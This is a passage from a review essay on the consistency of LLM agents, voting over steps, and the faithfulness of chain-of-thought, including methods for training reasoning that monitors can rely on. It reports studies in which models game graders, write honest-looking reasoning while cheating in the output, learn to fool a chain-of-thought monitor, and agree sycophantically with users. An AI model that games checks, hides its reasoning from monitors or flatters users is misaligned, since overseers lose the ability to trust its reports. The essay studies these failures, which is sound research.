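Llama's runs had taken different actions by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% of questions for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 72% of the time when its runs diverged that early and 86% when they diverged later. But hard questions could cause both the early divergence and the errors, and agreement at the second step predicted correctness little better than chance.

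Many agents have more tools and must fill in details such as names and dates. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) recorded 1,140 runs by six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

For two runs with tool sequences $s$ and $s'$, the similarity of the sequences is

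$$1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

where the edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. If one run searches the email, looks up the contact and creates the event, and another skips the lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Yagubyan compared arguments by the share of values that two calls have in common. Two calls that create a meeting on the same date at the same time, but with different titles, share two of four distinct values and score 0.5.

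Consistency averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Argument consistency fell to 0.52 for underspecified requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Model-task combinations with stable tool sequences were right 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the others. Argument consistency did not significantly predict success, and Yagubyan concludes that varying arguments are harmless.

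That claim is too strong. The scoring counted a run as wrong if it omitted a required tool, so unstable tool sequences lower accuracy partly by definition. Using different search terms across runs may do no harm, but using a different recipient or date could. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, but even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

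### Settling on a path

If early choices cause errors, we should be concerned about agents that settle too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of early commitment in Llama 3.1 70B's activations. They ran the model on 100 HotpotQA questions, ten times each, and compared the runs' internal states at the fourth step. When the states were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35).

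Much of this seems to come from what the runs had read. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in length better than the internal states did (−0.63), and the internal states added nothing significant once the researchers accounted for it. Similar states also did not indicate a right answer. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference that could be chance.

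Mehta and Datta also told the agent, after a few steps, to commit to a strategy. The length of its runs then varied 28% less than when they added neutral text as long as the instruction, but not reliably less than when they added nothing. The instruction did not improve accuracy, which was 90.8% with it and 92.3% with no added text. The researchers never observed an agent ignoring evidence that should have changed its approach, and they acknowledge that they have not shown any commitment to be premature.

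### Voting on every step

Voting can also take place before each action instead of after the whole run. At each step, the system samples several proposed actions from the same history and carries out only the most common one. An email agent would then send one email, whereas three complete runs would send three.

The difference in reliability can be large. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model errs on 0.1% of steps. One run succeeds with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With three votes per step, the wrong action wins only if at least two votes are wrong, which has a probability of at most

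$$3(0.001)^2(0.999) + (0.001)^3 \approx 0.000003$$

With three votes on each step, the whole task succeeds about 99.7% of the time. If the whole task is run three times instead, at least two runs succeed only 31% of the time. With eleven complete runs, at least two succeed 95% of the time, and the right result wins if all the failures end differently. But this takes 11,000 calls to the model, compared with 3,000 for voting on each step. If the task has 10,000 steps, only about one run in 22,000 succeeds, which makes voting on whole runs impractical. With three votes per step, the task still succeeds 97% of the time.

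These figures hold only if errors in the votes at each step are independent. If some situations mislead the model every time, it will make the same error in all three votes.

| Errors on a 1,000-step task | One sample per step | Three votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 37% | 99.7% |
| One in ten shared by all votes | 37% | 90% |
| All shared | 37% | 37% |

All the votes at a given step depend on the same agent history. If an email the agent has just opened makes a bad action more likely, voting can make that action more likely still, as it does with a planted cue, and the agent then carries the result into every later step.

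### A million steps without an error

Even if errors were independent, a system that took three votes per step would complete a million-step task only about 5% of the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) therefore used a stricter rule. Their system, MAKER, keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

Suppose only one wrong answer competes with the right one, which has probability $p$. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and the original is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as probable. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability

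$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. The lead $k$ needed for a given overall chance of success grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. With $k = 3$, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

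Each call had to cover a small piece of the task, because a sample counts towards the right answer only if every step in it is right. If each call handles $m$ steps and $p$ is the accuracy per step, the expected cost grows roughly in proportion to $1/p^{m-1}$. At 99% accuracy per step, handling 1,000 steps per call would cost about 23,000 times as much as handling one.

The system also needed answers that a program could check and compare exactly. It discarded replies that were misformatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. The error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 when replies exceeded about 700 tokens.

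Discarding these replies helped mostly by reducing shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and lower when they discarded both. Some steps were still unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of sampling. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt between votes, which might prevent one unlucky wording from causing errors in all of them.

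The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a known strategy reliably, so they supplied the strategy and left planning out. Each position has exactly one correct next move under that strategy, and the position contains everything the model needs. Few agent tasks are like this. For example, several different searches may be equally good first steps on a HotpotQA question, so there is no single right answer to vote for.

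Yagubyan's finding about arguments suggests that voting can also fail when samples agree on an action but differ on its details. For example, three samples may all propose creating a meeting, one for Tuesday at 10:00 in room B, another for Tuesday at 14:00 in room A, and the third for Wednesday at 10:00 in room A. No two calls match, so a vote on whole calls has no majority. A separate vote on each detail gives Tuesday at 10:00 in room A, which no sample proposed and which may clash with another booking.

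### From reasons to a stated decision to an action

Voting doesn't show whether an agent acts for the reasons it gives. The evidence suggests that an agent's final stated decision usually predicts its next command, but the reasons it gives before that decision predict the command less reliably.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models act on their stated decisions by having them play poker. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step, wrote its decision on a labelled line, and then gave its action in a fixed format. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. A program that instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" reported mismatches of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, because the reasoning mentions several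 options before settling on one.

The low rates are less impressive than they look, since a model that has just written "call" only has to copy the word. To test the earlier link, between the reasoning and the choice, Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it) and a rule. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Haiku's choice did not follow from its own numbers and rule in 11% of decisions, compared with only 3% for DeepSeek's model. All but one of Haiku's 218 mismatched choices were more cautious than the rule.

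In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. It called instead, explaining that its hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents. The rule would have predicted the wrong action, but the text gave a reason for the call that a sensible player might accept. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of such departures from 13.9% to 6.8%. This looks more like a conflict between two stated reasons than a hidden reason.

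Even when an agent's stated reason predicts its next action, a user can learn little from it about the next run. An agent's reasoning on a HotpotQA question may lead directly to its search, but another run on the same question may begin with different reasoning and a different search.

### Giving an agent another run's reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether an agent's action depends on its reasoning by swapping the reasoning text. Their agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. From time to time, the agent was told that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work this out from its history.

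Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. Nearly all the benefit came from reasoning the model wrote just before acting. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt added little in eight-step runs, although it helped in sixteen-step ones. Earlier reasoning could also mislead the agent if a file it had noted as unlocked had since become locked. When the agent acted without new reasoning in this situation, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with the notes in the prompt and 10 without them.

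For the swap, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model reason about each. When Qwen3-8B used the reasoning it had written for the locked version, it moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs. When it was given its reasoning for the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. The model had written these texts itself for almost identical prompts, so they were probably closer to what it would normally write than the handwritten sentences that had little effect in the blackmail scenario.

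Changing only the statements about the lock altered the move in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the plan at the end of the text rather than the fact the plan was based on. A supervisor who corrects a fact in an agent's reasoning but leaves the conclusion in place may therefore have no effect on the agent's action.

The result also varied by model. In a version where the lock had changed since the start, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs without swapped reasoning and in 39 with it. Swapping the reasoning had a smaller effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 7 of 303 pairs without the swap and in 12 with it.

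### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reports much weaker dependence on reasoning. The method replaces one step with a statement that contradicts it, lets the model write the remaining steps again, and compares the new answer $a^*$ with the original $a$. The score is

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

where $S$ is the similarity of the two answers in meaning, from 0 to 1, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the contradiction was strong enough and the answers are still very similar, the case counts as a violation.

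Khanzadeh applied this to the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the replacement step denied that humans cause global warming, but the final answer was almost identical to the original.

The paper concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is largely for show, but its own description suggests another explanation. The model often detected the contradiction in a later step and reverted to what it had learned. The method counts these corrections as violations, a problem it shares with earlier editing tests. The objection to Lanham and colleagues' editing tests also applies to factual questions, because GPT-4o can answer many of them without any reasoning.

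The numbers are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes a set of 500 questions but reports an overall violation rate of 77% from 30 audits. The separate rates can't all come from those 30, since a rate of 92% requires at least 12 cases and one of 96% at least 23, for a total of at least 35. The reported experiments also involve only question answering, with no tool calls or actions, so they provide little evidence on whether agents' stated reasons predict their actions.

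### Robots that write down a plan

Some robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A few of these models write a plan first, and their developers say a person could read and correct it.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm and the model DeepThinkVLA. The researchers renamed the objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts at ten tasks in each condition.

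| Instruction | Reasoning | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names the wrong object | −20.8 points |
| Names the wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | −85.8 points |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | −38.0 points |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction. The robot's movements therefore depended on the reasoning, but also directly on the instruction. The remaining gap of 38 points was much larger than the 5 to 15 points the researchers had expected. They chose tasks in which language alone determines the goal. Corrupting the reasoning did less damage in three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal. Many of the renamed objects were also absent from the scene, so the robot could not have carried out the wrong instruction. A wrong but feasible instruction might have counteracted the correct reasoning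 more strongly.

A robot can also write the right plan but fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that their model's written plans were always correct on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the movements. The robot might plan to pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead. The researchers had the model propose several sequences of movements, simulated each one, and used another model to choose the sequence whose outcome best matched the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. Because the method selects by outcome rather than by majority vote, it can work even when most of the proposals are wrong, but it needs an accurate prediction of what each movement will do.

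Driving models often give justifications that don't fit the path they plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, by Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), checked five links between the camera image, a description of the scene, a justification, a chosen manoeuvre and the planned path. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 20,000 scenes from Germany. For a model trained only to imitate examples, the justification fitted the path in 43% of cases, and all five links held in 28%. Further training for accurate paths raised these figures to 59% and 43%, and training that also rewarded consistent links raised them to 71% and 61%.

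Foutter and colleagues accept that consistent links are necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, since the justification could still be a post-hoc rationalization. Gemini also labelled the examples used for the consistency reward, so the model trained on that reward may have learned to produce what Gemini would label consistent.

The researchers then edited dangers such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up, and another wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without braking. The model with the consistency training recognised the danger in its reasoning and planned a matching response in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. Both models failed in more than 90% of scenes, and the difference between them is too small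 to show that one is better.

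## Training models for faithful reasoning and coherent answers

Every method for training better reasoning has the same problem as the driving model's consistency reward. Developers can reward only what a program can score, and training can raise the score without making the reasoning a better account of the decision. Training can also change the decision, which the developer may not want.

### Rewarding only the answer

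A reward for correct answers, like the one used to train R1-Zero, doesn't depend on what the reasoning discloses. OpenAI argues that such training should still keep reasoning candid and useful, because it never penalizes what the model writes in its reasoning and it selects text that helps produce the answer. But training can select text for its usefulness only on tasks where the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer.

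Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks. They cut the reasoning after every token and recorded the probability of the model's final answer. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

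where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose the probability stays at 0.1 for half of the text and then jumps to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the score is about 0.18. If the jump comes after a tenth of the text, the score is about 0.04.

They also measured sufficiency. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

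Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the written reasoning probably contributed little. In a matrix task, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

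A low causal score doesn't show that the text is false, just as an unchanged answer in the editing tests doesn't. The sufficiency score can also penalise reasoning that refers to "the matrix" without copying it out, because a reader who can't see the question couldn't follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found two remedies: training first on a few good examples of reasoning, or adding both scores to the reward. Adding the scores to the reward matched the accuracy of ordinary training, but the scores it improved were the same ones it rewarded.

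Other results on reinforcement learning are mixed. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that it often reduced the share of vision-language models' responses whose reasoning was correct and matched the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that it can make models easier to monitor, and links this to less varied responses. In the more monitorable models, the answer often relied less on the reasoning, as measured by attention. Monitoring might therefore improve because the model has become more predictable, even if its answers depend no more on its written reasoning.

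### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers also reward brevity. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it. GLP rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem.

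The researchers trained on mathematics, then tested whether the reasoning helped other models predict decisions about similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one risk factor. If $a_{\text{no}}$ is the predictors' accuracy without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

A rise from 70% to 80% closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction, so it scores 0.33.

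The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70%, and the model's score fell from 38% to about 21%. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and that model's score rose from 30% to 33%. Changes in the score correlated much more strongly with changes in how consistently the model answered (0.87) than with changes in reasoning length (0.46).

In the diabetes task, for example, before training Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After L1 training with a medium budget, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning changed less than its predictions and still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

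Voting might undo part of this damage. If every patient matched these averages, voting over many samples would restore the original predictions for patients with diabetic or normal glucose, but predictions for those with prediabetic glucose would remain close to random.

Monitor performance fell less, with no trained model's g-mean² on FACE-Eval dropping by more than 0.08. But on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong diagnosis, the shortest L1 budget lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. Some of the reasoning no longer mentioned the cue, and some presented it as confirming a diagnosis reached on clinical grounds.

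### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Prediction on related inputs can also serve as the reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models as follows:

1. Ask a two-option question with a cue, and ask it again without the cue.
2. Show another model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer from the first run, and have it predict the answer from the second.
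3. If the simulator is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator is right. The rewriting prompt asks for an explicit statement of the cue's influence.
4. Train the model to make the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The reward favours reasoning that reports a cue's influence when there was one and doesn't claim it otherwise, but it does not discourage the use of cues. Hase and Potts measured accuracy in both cases with g-mean, the square root of the score that OpenAI uses. For gpt-oss-120b, g-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On the set about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

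These gains came from the reasoning. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well before training as after it.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model argued that the act was minor and agreed with the user. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and still agreed with the user. The new text makes the sycophancy plain, but it may not describe what the old model did. The user's opinion could originally have influenced the argument itself, as in the résumé and professor experiments, whereas the trained model reaches its own conclusion and then overrides it.

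The training carried over to new cues and new sets of questions. On cues that Qwen3-235B had not seen in training, g-mean rose from 35% to 70%. The training did not carry over well to cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. In that experiment, g-mean rose from 34% to 72% for ordinary cues but only from 53% to 57% for those arguing against an option.

Hase and Potts also trained models on altered questions without cues, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets this was because the model's answers had become more predictable. Training on questions with cues did not help with these questions, or vice versa. A model trained to report that it followed a professor's opinion may therefore still omit the influence of a postcode, which doesn't suggest an answer.

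### Tying the output to the reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward reasoning that is informative about the output. Their measure is an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each prompt $x$, they sample $K = 16$ responses, each with reasoning $c_i$ and output $o_i$, and calculate

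$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(o_i \mid x, c_k)$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.2 over all 16 texts. The estimate is then log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every text, the estimate is zero, because the particular text makes no difference.

They tested the reward on three tasks that a 7-billion-parameter model could cheat on. It could write code that passed only two visible tests, give a negative number that the mathematics grader always accepted, or translate a theorem into a trivial statement that would compile. When the model was rewarded only for the task, and not for fooling the monitor, the monitor still became much less accurate on the mathematics and theorem tasks as training went on. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning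 and then cheated in its output. Adding a reward for fooling the monitor made the monitor worse on all three tasks.

The mutual-information reward kept the monitor accurate and changed the model's behaviour. Cheating disappeared from the coding task during training, never became established in mathematics, and became less common on the theorem task. One explanation is that a model has trouble writing honest-looking reasoning for a dishonest output when the two have to match.

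A separate judge rated how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the coding task, coverage was 0.81 with the task reward, 1.67 with the monitor reward added, and 2.60 with mutual information added as well. But in mathematics, the monitor reward alone raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 while making the monitor less accurate, so reasoning that looks complete can still conceal cheating.

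A model could also raise the score by copying its answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on GPQA with prompts that described the grader. When told that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the model included the answer at least twice in 55% of its reasoning texts, compared with 4% under the ordinary prompt. The researchers consider gaming rare, because a judge found an explicit attempt in only about 1% of cases and the estimate rose only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.064. Still, the copying suggests that the model responds to knowledge of the reward. Under the ordinary prompt, accuracy was 81.6% with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone, but this gap did not appear with the other prompts.

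Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that this is not enough. In the first version of the loan example, the words "too heavy" make a refusal almost certain, so the reasoning would score well on informativeness without mentioning the postcode.

### Naming the sources in the answer

Users often see only the answer, so they may never see a disclosure in the reasoning. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to end each response with a line that names any supplied information the answer relied on, or "none".

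Their method, CREDIT, first tests whether the information influenced the answer. If the model gives the suggested answer, it answers the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if at most one of those four answers matches it, and as not influential if at least three do. Zhou and colleagues then correct the final line to match this result, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

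Some labels will be wrong by chance. If a model gives the suggested answer 40% of the time with or without the suggestion, there is about a 48% chance that at most one of four reruns will give that answer. Nearly half of the answers that match the suggestion would therefore count as influenced by it, even though it had no effect.

Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on influential and non-influential information, so guessing scores 0.5. Eleven leading commercial and open models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Training with CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, the model named none of the suggestions that influenced it, and afterward it missed only 14%. When its answers agreed with the user, so that agreement alone could not reveal the influence, its score rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

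Training the reasoning to acknowledge the suggestion did not have this effect. A model trained that way scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in its final line.

The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's gains carried over. The full training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, but not the types in the last three rows.

| Source of the information | Before training | Trained on user suggestions only | Full training |
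|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on one source of influence made the model worse at naming others. When a tool output had influenced its answer, it usually wrote "none". The gains on types it wasn't trained on also shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts.

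CREDIT changed what the model reported, which would leave users better informed, but its reliance on suggestions stayed largely the same. With wrong suggestions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 59% before training and 57% after. Training also made the answer more likely to contradict the reasoning. Models sometimes draft the answer's final line in their reasoning, and the final line contradicted that draft in 26% of such cases after training, up from 2% before.

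### Fine-tuning on disrupted reasoning

LIFT also uses its score for replaced steps to choose training examples. Swaroop and colleagues discarded continuations that scored below 0.5, as well as those that scored above 8, because these were usually incoherent. They then trained the model on the text after the false step, giving more weight to continuations with higher scores.

For Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 0.58 to 1.33 on GSM8K and from 0.09 to 0.45 on StrategyQA, compared with a model fine-tuned only on final answers. Scores rose significantly for all three models on all three sets of questions.

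Part of this rise may have come from the models getting worse at recovering from mistakes. LIFT discards most of the examples in which a model noticed the irrelevant fact and recovered, so it trains the model to be led astray. But scores also rose on a test that only cuts the reasoning short, from 3.47 to 4.66 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. That test contains no false step to follow, so the models probably did come to depend more on their written reasoning.

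Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral 7B scored 41% on GSM8K with LIFT and 50% without it. Their two additional tests measure the same dependence on the text. The researchers did not test whether the trained models mention cues.

### Rewarding the same answer with and without a cue

A developer can try to remove an influence on a model's answers rather than train the model to disclose it. Chua and colleagues introduced one such method, bias-augmented consistency training, in 2024. The model answers a question without a biasing cue, then learns to give the same response when the prompt includes one. In Pres and colleagues' terms, this optimises consistency between two inputs.

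If the training works, the cue no longer affects the model's answer, so reasoning that leaves it out is accurate. If the training works only partly, it may make the remaining influence harder to detect, because the model learns to imitate target responses that were written without the cue and so can't mention it.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested the method on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. The method made the models less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion, without reducing their accuracy on MMLU. A variant that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts, rather than its responses, did about as well.

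However, the clean response is not necessarily right. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to models they had deliberately given a fault. Chua and colleagues' method reduced reward hacking by an average of 48.5 percentage points. But it raised sycophancy by an average of 10 points and reduced it in only 7 of 20 runs, which could be chance. The activation variant raised sycophancy by 18.8 points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs, which is very unlikely to be chance.

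Africa and Mani explain that their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so training copied this behavior to the other prompts. The 2025 study had started with ordinary models, whose responses to clean prompts were usually sound. Results also varied with the starting model in Africa and Mani's own data. Averaged over their methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama base models and had almost no effect on the versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

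The method also covers only the cues that developers think to vary. If a bank trains its model to ignore a manager's opinion, the loan applications without that opinion still contain the postcode, so the training would preserve whatever effect the postcode has.

### Training on the majority answer

Voting can supply a training signal when the right answers are unknown. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each sample that matches the majority answer. The process then repeats with the updated model.

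Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer relative to every other answer. If the right answer starts at 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each, the right answer reaches 84% after three rounds. A single sample is then nearly as accurate as a vote was before training. But if one wrong answer starts at 50% and the right one at 40%, the wrong one reaches 89% and the right one falls to 9%.

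More samples don't solve this, because a larger vote only makes the model's favoured answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on the errors caused by too few samples.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often as problems get harder. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this failure as one that develops during training, as a wrong majority answer displaces correct ones that the model could produce at the start.

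Weak majorities can have an outsized effect. Some training algorithms subtract the average reward from each sample's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If a share $f$ of the samples match the majority, each of those samples gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

This is 0.5 when 80% of samples agree but 2 when only 20% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes withholding the reward unless one answer is clearly ahead. Wang and colleagues instead make updates more cautious when agreement is low, and their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 comparisons. Neither approach helps when most samples agree on a wrong answer, because that looks the same as agreement on a right one. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as the tool checks in *Tool Verification*.

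The reward never depends on the reasoning, so it gives the model no more incentive to disclose an influence than a reward for correct answers does. It also strengthens any influence that shifts the majority. In the first version of the loan example, three rounds of doubling would move the refusal rates for the two postcodes from 70% and 30% to about 95% and 5%. A single answer would then show nearly the same bias as a large vote, and the high agreement between samples would make each decision look more certain than before training.
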